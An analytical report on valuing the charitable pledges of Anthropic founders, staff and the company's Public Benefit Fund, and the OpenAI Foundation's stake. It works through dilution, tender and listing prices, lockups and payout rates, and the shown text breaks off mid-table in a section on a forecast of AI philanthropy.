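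Converting preferred shares to common shares can also cause valuation errors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, reports that Series H investors paid $589.01 per preferred share. In September Anthropic split its common stock 10-for-1, so each of those preferred shares now converts into ten common shares at $58.90 each. An analyst who multiplies the old price by the new number of shares will overstate a holding tenfold.

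Staff often own options as well as shares. An option to buy a share at $20 yields only $38.90 when the share sells for $58.90. Staff who leave may also lose unvested awards, and restrictions on selling reduce what a buyer would pay today, which is the marketability discount discussed earlier.

### Four prices for one company

A private company can have several prices at once, because different people set them for different purposes.

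| Price | Who sets it | What it values | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding round | The company and a few investors | New preferred shares | Goes out of date quickly, and common shares may be worth less |
| Tax appraisal | An independent appraiser | Common shares | Relies heavily on the last funding round |
| Tender offer | The company and the buyers it invites | Shares that staff already own | Outsiders cannot bid |
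| Secondary market | Individual buyers and sellers | Existing shares, usually in small trades | Few trades and little information |

US companies that give staff options use the tax appraisal, known as a 409A valuation, to set a defensible price for their common stock. Without such a price, the options could trigger an immediate tax bill. Appraisers look at the last funding round, similar listed companies, forecasts of cash flow and recent deals in the company's shares. They redo the appraisal every year, or sooner after a major event.

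In early 2026 the other three prices for Anthropic moved far apart. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported that staff would sell at the pre-money valuation of the February funding round. This was 8% below the round's $380 billion post-money valuation only because the latter included the cash raised, so buyers paid about the same price per share for staff's stock as investors had paid for new preferred shares. This is further evidence that the liquidation preference was worth little.

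By early May, about a month after the tender closed, trades on Forge Global, a marketplace for private shares, implied a valuation of Anthropic above $1 trillion. In *Anthropic's tender priced at $350B. The market said $1T*, Smalera (2026) argues that tender prices are not market prices, because the company chooses who can buy and sell, the main buyers often own large stakes already, and no outsider can offer a different price. Many Anthropic employees declined to sell, leaving buyers with fewer shares than they wanted. Smalera works for Augment, which provides data and brokerage services for private shares and so has an interest in the secondary market's reputation.

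Timing explains at least part of the gap. Anthropic and its investors settled the price in February. Within days of the tender's close, Anthropic disclosed that its annualised revenue had passed $30 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. Investors then offered to invest at a valuation of $800 billion. A valuation of $350 billion could have been fair in February and far too low by late April.

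The Series H round supported the secondary market valuation a few weeks later. But that doesn't make secondary prices reliable in general, because the trades are small and the buyers often know little about the company. According to Smalera, tender and secondary prices roughly agreed for the payments company Stripe. An analyst valuing a pledge can reasonably start from the price in the latest large deal in which new investors paid cash, and use a wider range if secondary prices are far from it.

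### The founders' $37.8 billion

All seven of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer used Forbes's estimate that each owned about 1.8% of the company:

7 founders × 1.8% × $380 billion × 80% = $38.3 billion

Transformer rounded each founder's pledge down to $5.4 billion and multiplied by seven, which gives $37.8 billion. It describes this as nearly ten times everything Coefficient Giving had ever given away. AsiaOne later put Coefficient's total since 2014 at more than $8 billion, which makes the ratio less than five.

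The next table keeps each founder's stake at 1.8% and changes only the valuation. The 2023 valuation comes from *Anthropic's billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* (Fore, 2026), and the early 2025 valuation comes from Augment's *What Anthropic's $350B round means for secondary pricing*.

| Date | Valuation of Anthropic | Value of the pledge at 1.8% each |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | $4.1 billion | $0.4 billion |
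| Early 2025 | $61.5 billion | $6.2 billion |
| Late 2025 | $183 billion | $18.4 billion |
| February 2026 | $380 billion | $38.3 billion |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | $97.3 billion |

The earlier values are somewhat too low, because the founders owned more of the company before it issued shares to later investors. When Anthropic's valuation was $183 billion, Forbes estimated each founder's wealth at $3.7 billion, or about 2% of the company. At that estimate, the pledge would be worth $20.7 billion.

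Anthropic's listing filing shows that the last value is too high. According to Lichtenberg, the founders together held about 1.69 billion shares on 30 September 2026, with individual holdings between 232 million and 244 million. At the Series H price, 80% of those shares were worth about $79 billion, not $97 billion. At the $83 offer price, they were worth $112 billion, the figure AsiaOne reports.

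Anthropic's fully diluted valuation of about $1.5 trillion at the offer price implies roughly 18 billion shares, so each founder owned about 1.3%. This is lower than Forbes's 1.8% partly because of dilution and partly because of an error in the original estimate. Working back to February separates the two causes. The Series H price and valuation imply 16.4 billion shares after that round, of which up to 1.1 billion were new. That leaves roughly 15.3 billion shares before the round, so a founder with 241 million owned about 1.6%.

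By this reckoning, Forbes's estimate was about 14% too high when Transformer used it. One possible cause is that Forbes divided the founders' shares by the shares outstanding instead of the larger, fully diluted number. The reconstruction is also uncertain, partly because Anthropic may have given staff more stock between February and May. If it did, the founders owned slightly more than 1.6% in February, and the error was smaller.

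The fall from 1.6% to 1.3% is due to dilution, some of it from Series H and stock awards. Anthropic (2026) also reports that investors bought 1.127 billion shares in the November listing, nearly all of them new. The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Change to the calculation | Value of the pledge |
|---|---|
| Original inputs: 1.8% each at $380 billion | $38 billion |
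| Correct the February stake to 1.58% | $34 billion |
| Raise the valuation to $1.5 trillion | $132 billion |
| Allow for dilution to 1.33% | $112 billion |

The change in price matters far more than the other two, but updating only the price would have given $151 billion, an overestimate of about a third. The simplest way to avoid this error is to multiply the number of shares the founders own by the price per share, because dilution does not change how many shares they own.

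Even the share counts need minor corrections. They include about 2.8 million options and stock units for each founder, just over 1% of the average holding, and the options cost money to exercise. They exclude 4.6 million shares that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has already moved into donor-advised funds. They also exclude Benjamin Mann, an early employee often called a co-founder, whose stake is not in the filing's ownership table.

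The price was also unclear just before the listing. In late October, Wall Street estimates put the valuation at about $2 trillion. At that valuation, the pledge would have been worth $159 billion by Lichtenberg's figures, 42% more than at the offer price three weeks later.

### How little staff could sell

Before the listing, Anthropic's staff had few chances to sell their shares. The tender offer of early 2026 let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of stock, which was less than 2% of the company at the tender price.

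The most detailed account of the result is unofficial. It comes from someone who advises donors, who relied partly on private information and describes some of the numbers as quick guesses. By this account, staff sold about $5 billion of shares, with a limit of $10 million per person before tax. Their donor-advised funds (DAFs) sold another $250 million. Staff wanted the DAFs to sell more, but either Anthropic or the DAF provider capped the sales.

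The limit was especially tight for the founders. At the tender price, a 1.6% stake was worth about $5.5 billion, so a founder who sold the maximum would have turned less than 0.2% of it into cash. All seven together could have raised at most $70 million, while Transformer's figure for their pledge was more than 500 times as large.

By the same account, the DAFs held only about 1% of the shares that staff had pledged to them, and employees still owned the rest. An analyst using the conversion formula should therefore have applied a probability of transfer to almost all of this stock. Including the pledges in a total for "shares in DAFs" would have made it about a hundred times too high.

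Still, $250 million was a lot for the charities that might receive it. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in Manifund's table, gave $409 million to AI safety in 2025. But the DAFs' owners also support other causes.

In hindsight, the cap may have increased the money that staff can eventually give. The tender price was about $25 a share, adjusted for the later split. The shares that the DAFs sold for $250 million would have been worth about $830 million at the offer price. Shares that the cap kept unsold rose by the same proportion, although charities had to wait longer for the money and nobody could have been sure the price would rise.

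### The OpenAI Foundation's stake

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, already owns its shares, so there is no risk of a broken pledge. OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 left the foundation with 26% of the company's commercial arm. Claw Times (2026) puts the stake at about $130 billion after the restructuring, which matches the valuation of roughly $500 billion in OpenAI's employee share sale that month.

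EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation held $140.2 billion of equity at the end of 2025, plus rights to further shares worth $26.8 billion. Counting the rights raises the total by 19%, so two correct reports for the same date can differ by that much.

Later estimates often multiply 26% by a newer valuation. Your AI Reference's *Anthropic confidentially files draft S-1 with SEC* (2026) reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. On that basis the stake was worth about $220 billion in May. However, if the whole $122 billion bought new shares and the foundation bought none of them, its stake fell from 26% to about 22%:

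26% × (1 − 122/852) ≈ 22.3%

The stake would then have been worth $190 billion. The same adjustment matters more at the latest price. OpenAI raised another $11 billion in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026).

| Date | Valuation of OpenAI | 26% stake | Stake after dilution by the two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
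| October 2025 | $500 billion | $130 billion | $130 billion |
| March–May 2026 | $852 billion | $222 billion | $190 billion |
| November 2026 | $1.25 trillion | $325 billion | $276 billion |

The last column excludes the share rights and ignores stock awards to staff, which would dilute the foundation's stake further. About $275 billion is a reasonable estimate of the equity's value in November, though it depends on a price that a few investors set for a small block of shares.

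It is unclear how much of this the foundation may sell. OpenAI is not publicly listed, so the foundation needs private buyers. Staff sold $6.6 billion of shares in the October 2025 tender, about 5% of the value of the foundation's stake at the time. Raising $25 billion would take nearly four sales of that size. But investors put $122 billion into OpenAI in March, so the foundation might raise the money much faster by selling alongside a large funding round, if the company and its new investors allowed it.

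The OpenAI Foundation has promised $25 billion for curing diseases and for "AI resilience", its term for helping society prepare for AI. In March 2026 it said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in those two areas and in jobs and community programmes. That is about 0.5% of its diluted stake at the time. For comparison, a private foundation with $167 billion would have to pay out more than $8 billion a year to meet the 5% minimum.

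The OpenAI Foundation's payments have been far smaller. It granted about $41 million in 2025, or 0.025% of its year-end holdings. Nearly all of this was the $40.5 million it awarded to 208 community organisations in December, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. It later awarded another $9.5 million from the same fund. In October 2026 it announced $50 million more for 163 nonprofits, which its *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes as community services, arts organisations and local journalism.

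These awards total $100 million and have little to do with reducing catastrophic risk. An estimate of AI safety funding should exclude nearly all of them. It could include some of the foundation's spending on AI resilience, but only after checking what each grant pays for. Using the value of the stake instead would overstate AI safety funding by several orders of magnitude.

### Stakes of early investors

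Notice.co's *Anthropic Report* (2024) names Tallinn among Anthropic's notable investors. The size of his stake is unclear, and the news that it made him a billionaire hardly narrows it down, because his net worth had already been about $900 million. An increase of just over $100 million would have been enough, which at the offer price is less than 0.01% of Anthropic. A 0.1% stake would be worth $1.5 billion.

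Knowing what an investor paid would help, but the analyst would also need to know when they invested. Someone who invested $10 million at the $4.1 billion valuation of spring 2023 bought 0.24% of the company. If later share issues halved that percentage, the stake was worth about $1.8 billion at the offer price. The same amount invested at the $183 billion valuation of late 2025 would have grown to at most $82 million.

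Without those details, Tallinn's past grants remain a better guide to his giving than his Anthropic stake.

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna also invested early in Anthropic. They are the main funders of Coefficient Giving. AsiaOne reports that, according to their spokesperson, they moved their stake into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. The probability of transfer is therefore 1, higher than for a pledge. But the payout rate is unknown, and outsiders cannot look up the nonprofit's tax return without knowing its name.

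The value on that return may also be misleading. If the couple transferred the stake at the $183 billion valuation, the nonprofit would have recorded about an eighth of what it was worth at the offer price, before allowing for dilution. An earlier transfer would have produced an even lower figure.

If the nonprofit pays for grants that Coefficient Giving recommends, those dollars will appear in Coefficient's totals. An analyst who adds an estimate for the Anthropic stake to a forecast of Coefficient's giving may then count them twice.

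### Early forecasts of staff giving

In early 2025, when Anthropic was reportedly raising money at a valuation of about $60 billion, one rough estimate of staff giving appeared online:

$60 billion × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 4 = $90 million a year

The first two fractions reduced the valuation to $9 billion of relevant equity. The others were based on the assumption that a fifth of employees would give away a fifth of their equity over four years. Matching gifts from Anthropic could raise the total to $180 million or $360 million a year, depending on the matching ratio. One critic thought the assumed share of employees giving was very optimistic and expected the founders' decisions to matter most.

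The valuation turned out to be the most inaccurate input. Replacing $60 billion with $1.5 trillion multiplies the estimate by 25, to $2.25 billion a year before matching. The fraction given may also have been much too low. The estimate implied that donors would give 0.6% of the company over four years, while the founders' pledge alone came to about 7.5% of it at the listing, roughly twelve times as much. However, the founders have yet to give most of those shares and have not set a four-year deadline.

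In a later forecast, made around the time of the $183 billion valuation, one commenter guessed that Anthropic employees with ties to effective altruism owned $20 billion of its stock. If three quarters of them gave half their stock, charities would receive $7.5 billion. A sceptic replied that half was about ten times too high, because people who choose well-paid careers in order to donate typically give about 5% of their income. The sceptic predicted $250 million to $1 billion in total, with perhaps $100 million in the first few years.

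The tender soon made the lower end look doubtful, since staff's DAFs received $250 million in cash from one sale. The forecast of donations could still have been right for a while, because the DAFs had not necessarily granted any of the money to working charities. But income was a poor guide to the behaviour of people whose shares had become worth far more than their salaries.

This forecast could prove more wrong about the fraction of Anthropic given away than about the company's price. Its upper figure of $1 billion was about 0.5% of Anthropic's value at the time. The valuation then rose about eightfold, while the founders' pledge covers roughly fourteen times that 0.5% share. If the founders give only a small part of what they have promised, the price will be the larger error.

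Both forecasters reasonably used the current valuation, since investors had just paid it or were about to, and Anthropic could easily have failed. Treating the result as a budget without a range around it would be a mistake. Even in the spring of 2026, the donor adviser who described the tender expected Anthropic to be worth about $900 billion if it listed at the end of the year, 40% less than its value at the offer price.

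## Anthropic's pledged shares after its stock market listing

Forecasts made before November 2026 had to guess the market price of Anthropic's shares. The listing established one, but it was not stable. Anthropic had marketed the shares at $70 to $78 and sold them at $83. They opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed that day at $97.17. Canelakes reports closing prices of $88.91 on 20 November and $87.64 on 23 November. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives $88.30 for 20 November, but the higher figure fits the 8.5% fall that Canelakes reports for that day.

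Donors got very little cash from the listing itself. According to Anthropic (2026), existing shareholders sold only 23.6 million of the 980 million shares in the main offering, for about $2 billion. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expects to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a private sale to seven technology companies. Anthropic plans to spend that money on general corporate purposes, including computing power, so it doesn't belong in an estimate of philanthropy.

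The charitable shares fall into four groups, each with a different owner: the Public Benefit Fund, employee pledges, the company's match and the founders' pledges.

### The Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic put 846,840,960 Class N shares into its Public Benefit Fund in October 2026. They equalled 5% of its fully diluted shares on 30 June and were worth about $74 billion at $87.64 a share. Issuing these shares, and then roughly 1.4 billion more in the listing and private sale, diluted the stake to roughly 4.4%.

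Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) made its 5% share pledge subject to stockholder approval. Eight days later, the company filed its S-1, which describes the shares as already contributed. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) found no mention of a vote in the filing.

Until Anthropic's board approves a separate governance structure for the fund, the board decides what the fund pays out and may donate, transfer or sell the shares. According to Zinner, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, and the founders' single Class F share carries a majority of the vote for the other three. The trustees have no financial stake, which gives some protection against self-dealing, but they appoint their own successors, and no outside charity has a say.

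Anthropic says it made the fund a wholly owned company instead of a tax-exempt charity so that it could switch between kinds of giving, such as large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people. It gives job losses from AI as an example of a problem the fund might address. It has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. Because the fund is not a private foundation, the 5% minimum payout does not apply.

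The S-1, as Token Runner quotes it, counts the fund's shares as legally outstanding, but not as outstanding for accounting purposes while the subsidiary holds them. This makes sense because Anthropic still owns the shares through the subsidiary and has not yet given them away. Two correct counts of Anthropic's shares can therefore differ by 847 million, depending on whether they include the fund's shares.

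Anthropic's board may add up to 2% of the company to the fund each time the share price rises 50% above the previous milestone, starting from the offer price. The first three milestones are $124.50, $186.75 and about $280. To reach a milestone, the shares must have closed above it on at least 90 of the last 120 trading days, and their average price over the ten days before the new shares are issued must also be above it.

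If the share price rose 42% from its 23 November close to $124.50 and stayed there, the fund's existing shares would be worth about $105 billion. A full 2% addition would bring about $48 billion more. Together, the price rise and the addition would roughly double the fund's value. The board has no obligation to add anything, so an estimate should give any additions their own probability.

### Employee pledges and the match

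About half of Anthropic's staff have pledged shares to charity through its equity donation programme. Anthropic adds three shares for each share that longer-serving employees give and one for each share that newer employees give.

Both versions have a cap. Anthropic's job advertisements from 2023 offered the 3-to-1 match on up to half of an employee's equity grant, and later ones offered the 1-to-1 match on up to a quarter. The change is larger than the ratios suggest. Consider two employees who each have a grant of 10,000 shares and pledge the maximum:

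| | Employee gives | Anthropic adds | Charity receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-to-1, up to half | 5,000 | 15,000 | 20,000 |
| 1-to-1, up to a quarter | 2,500 | 2,500 | 5,000 |

Charity can receive up to 200% of the number of shares the employee was originally granted under the older terms, but at most 50% under the newer ones.

Canelakes cites an estimate by the news site TechCrunch that employees have pledged about $23 billion of stock, which would bring in roughly $53 billion of matching shares. The average match is about 2.3 to 1, which implies that nearly two thirds of the pledged stock qualifies for the higher ratio. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, so if half of them made all the pledges, they would have pledged an average of $8.7 million each. Early employees with large grants probably account for most of the total, and some of them may have left.

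A pledged share belongs to the employee until it moves into a donor-advised fund. Anthropic matches a share only if the employee gives it. The older terms match each share with three more, so charity receives four fewer shares for each one that an employee on those terms pledges but doesn't give.

### The founders' pledges

The seven founders have pledged 80% of their shares, or about 1.35 billion shares. Anthropic does not match these gifts. A 3-to-1 match would require about 4 billion more shares, over a fifth of the company, and Anthropic's own total for charitable shares is too small to include them.

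The founders still own nearly all of these shares and can change their minds. They have not settled the recipients, amounts or dates. However, AsiaOne reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said at least one co-founder would donate within weeks to Trump Accounts, a children's savings programme.

Anthropic's founders have little need to keep their ordinary shares to control the company, because their Class F share would keep its majority of the general vote even if they gave all their ordinary shares away. Anthropic has also found a way to keep votes when shares go to charity. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes two irrevocable proxies that let Dario Amodei vote the shares of two charitable shareholders, while the charities keep ownership.

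The table summarises the position of each group in late November 2026.

| Shares | Owner | Who can cancel the gift | When they can be sold | Required payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | Anthropic, through its LLC | Anthropic's board | When the board decides; no timetable | None |
| Employee pledges not yet transferred | The employee | The employee, unless the pledge terms are binding | Mostly from spring 2027 | None |
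| Employee shares already in a DAF | The DAF's sponsor | Nobody | When any lockup on them ends | None |
| Match not yet paid | Anthropic | Lapses if the employee does not give | After Anthropic transfers them | None |
| Founders' pledges | Each founder | Each founder | Some around May 2027, the rest by November 2027 | None |

### Repricing the $156 billion

TechCrunch estimated on the first day of trading that Anthropic's charitable commitments were worth about $156 billion. At a share price of about $95, it counted $80 billion for the fund, $23 billion for employee pledges and $53 billion for the match. All three consist of shares, so dividing each value by $95 gives the number of shares, which can then be revalued at any other price. The table also includes the founders' pledges and gives values in billions of dollars.

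| Holding | Shares (millions) | At $83 | At $87.64 | At $95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | 847 | 70 | 74 | 80 |
| Employee pledges | 242 | 20 | 21 | 23 |
| Match | 558 | 46 | 49 | 53 |
| **TechCrunch's total** | **1,647** | **136** | **144** | **156** |
| Founders' pledges | 1,352 | 112 | 118 | 128 |
| **All four** | **2,999** | **248** | **262** | **284** |

The first total changes by about $1.65 billion for every $1 change in the share price. At the opening price of $111.50, it would have been more than $180 billion. By the close on 23 November, three trading sessions later, it had fallen by about $40 billion, although no donor had changed their plans.

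TechCrunch left out the founders' pledges, which Canelakes calls the least certain of the channels. That is reasonable for an estimate of commitments, since the founders can withdraw and have set no dates. Adding the widely reported $112 billion for the founders to TechCrunch's $156 billion gives $268 billion, but that total values the founders' shares at $83 and everyone else's at $95. If all the shares are valued at the same price, the total is $248 billion at $83 or $284 billion at $95.

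### The claim that a fifth of Anthropic is for the public good

When it announced the fund, Anthropic said that "roughly 20%" of its shares would be dedicated to the public good, counting the founders' pledges, the employee programme and the fund. It gave no breakdown beyond the fund's 5%. The 20% figure can be checked by comparing the share counts above with the 16.9 billion fully diluted shares that Anthropic had on 30 June.

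| Holding | Share of the company |
|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | 5.0% |
| Founders' pledges | 8.0% |
| Employee pledges | 1.4% |
| Match | 3.3% |
| **Total** | **17.7%** |

Rounding could explain the difference between this figure and "roughly 20%". If the true figure was exactly 20%, the table is missing another 390 million shares. These most likely belong to the employee programme, which TechCrunch had to estimate, since the figures for the fund and the founders' holdings come from Anthropic's filing. Employee pledges and the match would then be worth $113 billion at $95 a share instead of $76 billion, or about 50% more.

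Anthropic has issued new shares since June, so the same holdings now make up about 16% of the company, down from 20%. Multiplying the latest valuation by 20% would overstate their value by about a quarter.

The 20% figure already includes all the shares in TechCrunch's total. An analyst who values that 20% at about $300 billion and then adds $156 billion for the fund and the employee programme counts those shares twice.

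Shares can also be counted twice when they are transferred. Suppose an employee pledges 1,000 shares and transfers them to a DAF, and Anthropic adds 3,000. The DAF sponsor's accounts will show 4,000 shares. If a list of pledges still includes the original 1,000 and a list of company commitments still includes the 3,000, adding the three sources gives 8,000. The safest method is to count each share once, under its current owner. The stake that Moskovitz and Tuna moved into a nonprofit came from outside investors and is not included in the 20%.

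### When the shares can be sold

Most holders face a lockup of up to 180 days from the prospectus of 18 November 2026. It would end on 17 May 2027, but could end sooner, after Anthropic publishes its results for the first quarter of 2027. The founders' lockup lasts up to 365 days, until 18 November 2027, but could end earlier, after the third-quarter results. Some of their shares may become eligible for sale around the 180-day mark. Anthropic set out the earliest resale dates in an amended filing on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026).

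The early-release conditions probably make little difference to a yearly estimate. Companies usually publish first-quarter results in late April or May and third-quarter results in late October or November, so an early release would come only a few weeks before the lockup was due to end. Even with an early release, employees could not give most of their shares in 2026, and the founders would have only the last couple of months of 2027 to give most of theirs.

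These dates are well known, so traders can prepare for them. MarketWatch warns that billions of locked-up shares could push the price down over the next year. The $87.64 price may already reflect some of that pressure, since buyers in November knew about the May date.

The four groups of charitable shares total about 3 billion, more than two and a half times the 1.127 billion shares that Anthropic and its shareholders sold in the public offering. One informal estimate posted online is that selling 10% of the company evenly over the six months after the listing would lower the share price by about 8%. The person who posted it got the number from a quick query to Claude and warned that it was unstable.

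An 8% fall from $87.64 would take the price to about $80.60, below the offer price. The estimate is plausible, but it depends heavily on trading volume and volatility, which nobody knew before the shares traded. Ten percent of the company is about 1.9 billion shares. If the market traded 100 million shares a day with daily volatility of 3%, the square-root rule would give a final fall of 13% and an average loss of 9% for the seller. Doubling the volatility would double both. The estimate's timing is also unrealistic, because the lockups prevent most insiders from selling in those six months.

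If the fund's sales lowered the share price by 8%, every employee's and founder's pledge would also be worth 8% less. A charity with a small holding would hardly affect the price by selling, but the value of its shares depends on what much larger holders decide to do.

### What counts as a promise

The S-1 describes the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. US accounting rules for charities distinguish such intentions from promises. Under the FASB standard ASC 958-605, a charity records a promise as income when verifiable documents show that the donor made the promise and the charity received it. If the donor clearly keeps the right to withdraw, the charity treats the pledge as an intention to give and records nothing. If the promise depends on a condition, such as raising matching funds, the charity waits until it has met the condition before recording the income.

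The founders' pledges fail this test both because they are revocable and because they name no recipient, so no charity can record any part of the $112 billion. The Public Benefit Fund is similar for a charity, because Anthropic has set the shares aside but has not promised them to any particular recipient. The match is conditional on an employee's gift.

Anthropic's smaller commitments are much closer to promises in the accounting sense. In November it pledged $50 million through 2027 to a DAF at the San Francisco Foundation to support Bay Area nonprofits. The pledge has a named recipient, amount and period, and the foundation can record it if the agreement is documented and unconditional. The first $500,000 has gone to a food bank and three other local organisations. Anthropic told TechCrunch that the money did not come from the Public Benefit Fund.

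The accounting test is strict because a charity's lenders and donors rely on its accounts. A forecaster can still count a pledge that fails the test by estimating how likely it is to be kept. Some evidence suggests that the founders will keep theirs. They made it when Anthropic was founded, long before the shares were worth much, and have repeated it in public. Dario Amodei has already moved 4.6 million shares into DAFs. Those shares were worth about $400 million at $87.64 each, but they are only about 2% of what he held.

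### The record of the Giving Pledge

The closest precedent for the founders' promise is the Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started in 2010. Signatories promise to give at least half of their wealth to charity, during their lives or in their wills. The pledge is a moral commitment with no legal force.

The Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive US think tank, examined the 57 American individuals and couples who signed the Giving Pledge in its first year. In *The Giving Pledge at 15* (2025), it judged that eight of the 22 signatories who had died had met the pledge, and that Laura and John Arnold were the only living signatories who had. Those who were still billionaires had more than doubled their combined wealth since 2010, after inflation. The Giving Pledge called the report's data incomplete and its picture misleading.

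Much of the disagreement is about what to count. Living signatories can still fulfil the pledge through their wills, so the low number who have fulfilled it so far is weak evidence of how many eventually will. The institute also found that about 80% of the signatories' giving went to private foundations. These gifts count towards the pledge, but a foundation may take decades to spend the money.

The percentage a donor has given also depends on when their wealth is measured. Suppose a donor has $1 billion when signing and gives away $600 million, and investments then raise the remaining fortune to $3 billion. The donor has given 60% of the original wealth but only 17% of the later total, including the gifts. A supporter could correctly quote the first figure and a critic the second. The Anthropic founders avoided this problem by pledging a fraction of their shares. If the share price rises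 tenfold, the value of their pledge does too.

Eight out of 22 is 36%, which is a fair starting point for a cautious forecast, but the sample is small and consists mostly of people who became rich decades before they signed. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told AsiaOne that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", but he expects AI donors to act more urgently because they see the technology as both dangerous and transformative. However, a pledge to give 80% is much harder to fulfil than a pledge to give half.

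### Putting a probability on each holding

TechCrunch's total implicitly assigns a probability of 1 that shares from the fund, the employee pledges and the match will reach an outside charity or a DAF, and a probability of 0 that shares from the founders' pledges will. Few people would defend either number. The next table shows three other sets of illustrative probabilities, with values in billions of dollars at $87.64 a share.

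| Holding | Full value | Transferred by end of 2027 | Eventually, cautious | Eventually, trusting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | 74 | 5% | 60% | 95% |
| Employee pledges | 21 | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| Match | 49 | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| Founders' pledges | 118 | 5% | 36% | 85% |
| **Expected value** | **262** | **45** | **143** | **237** |

The cautious total almost equals TechCrunch's $144 billion at the same price, but this is a coincidence. The cautious total includes about $43 billion from the founders, whom TechCrunch excludes, and heavily discounts the rest.

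The founders' probability affects the result most. Raising it by ten percentage points adds about $12 billion, compared with $7 billion for the fund and $7 billion for employee pledges and the match together. Employee pledges and the match should have similar probabilities, because Anthropic pays the match only if employees give.

The probability that the fund will make its distributions is the hardest to judge. Anthropic has already issued the shares, which makes an outright reversal embarrassing, and it has promised to publish more about the fund's governance in the coming months. But a board that needed money for computing power could delay distributions for years without breaking any announced commitment. Insolvency is a smaller worry because, although creditors could claim the fund's assets, those assets are Anthropic shares, which would already be nearly worthless.

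The time limit affects the estimate more than any single probability does. Even someone who trusts every donor completely should expect only a modest part of the $262 billion to move by the end of 2027, because the founders' lockup lasts for most of that year and the fund has no timetable. Kumar Garg, the president of Renaissance Philanthropy, told AsiaOne that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard".

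### The match as a recorded expense

Anthropic's S-1 shows that the company recorded $541 million of expenses for its donation match in 2025, or about 4% of its operating expenses according to Token Runner. This figure reflects completed accounting rather than market prices. At $87.64 a share, the estimated value of the whole match is about 90 times as much.

Part of the gap is due to the share price. Judging by its funding rounds, Anthropic's split-adjusted share price was roughly $5 at the start of 2025 and $13 that autumn. At those prices, $541 million would equal about 42 million to 108 million shares, or 8% to 19% of the estimated match. The same shares would have been worth $3.6 billion to $9.5 billion on 23 November 2026.

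The remaining $39–45 billion is for shares that Anthropic had not recorded as an expense by the end of 2025. If employees keep their pledges, it will eventually have to record them, at much higher prices. In *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, Weinberg treats the expense as a cost to investors. It is a non-cash expense, but issuing another 450 to 516 million shares would reduce every other holder's percentage of the company by about 2.5%.

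The expense does not measure what charities received in 2025 either. If the unofficial account of the early 2026 tender offer is right, few pledged shares had reached DAFs by then, so Anthropic probably recorded much of the expense before the transfers. The $250 million the DAFs raised in that tender was less than 0.2% of the $156 billion headline figure.

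## From share value to yearly grants for AI safety

Once shares reach a charitable account, their effect on AI safety depends on how fast the account pays out, what fraction of the payments goes to AI safety, and how much money the field can use. There is less evidence on these factors than on share prices, and most published forecasts cover only the first.

### Payout rates by vehicle

The law sets a minimum payout only for private foundations. *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) puts the average payout at 5–9% a year for foundations and 20–25% for donor-advised funds (DAFs). Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford University, puts the DAF figure at 15–20% in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a public discussion from July 2026. He also says that even wealthy people have tended to give away only 1% or 1.5% a year.

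| Who holds the shares | Legal minimum | Typical yearly payout | Yearly grants from $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | 5% | 5–9% | $500–900 million |
| Donor-advised fund | None | 15–25% across all accounts | $1.5–2.5 billion |
| Company-owned LLC | None | No reliable average | Anything from zero upwards |
| The donor | None | 1–1.5% | $100–150 million |

The average DAF payout rate is probably too high to use for Anthropic's donors. Allardice and Goldberg (2026), in *AI is creating a new wave of philanthropists*, agree that about a quarter of DAF assets leave their accounts each year, but point out that a substantial portion goes to other DAFs. Both run organisations that would benefit if donors gave faster, though transfers between DAFs do raise the payout rate without helping any charity.

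The average payout across accounts is also a poor guide to payouts from the largest ones. Suppose a sponsor holds $100 million. One account has $80 million and grants 5% of it, or $4 million. The others have $20 million in total and grant 80%, or $16 million. The sponsor correctly reports a 20% payout, but most of the money is in an account that pays out 5%. Reich notes that industry reports do not break payouts down by fund, so outsiders cannot tell how common this is.

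Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund is an LLC, so it isn't required to make any grants. If it were a private foundation, it would have to grant about $3.7 billion a year, based on its $74 billion of shares.

The OpenAI Foundation's legal status matters even more. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, said in the same discussion that the foundation is technically a public charity but he suspects it will eventually become a private foundation. The 5% minimum on its stake of about $276 billion would then be $13.8 billion a year, compared with the $1 billion or more it planned to spend in the year from March 2026. The minimum also has a loophole. Reich argued that the foundation could legally meet its spending pledge by putting money into a DAF, although Berger doubted it would consider itself free to do so.

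### Ransohoff's $37 billion a year

Ransohoff published the best-known forecast of AI philanthropy in May 2026. She added three pools of assets and multiplied the total by a payout rate. The table shows her calculation and the same pools at late November values, in billions of dollars.

| Pool | Her calculation | May 2026 | November 2026 |
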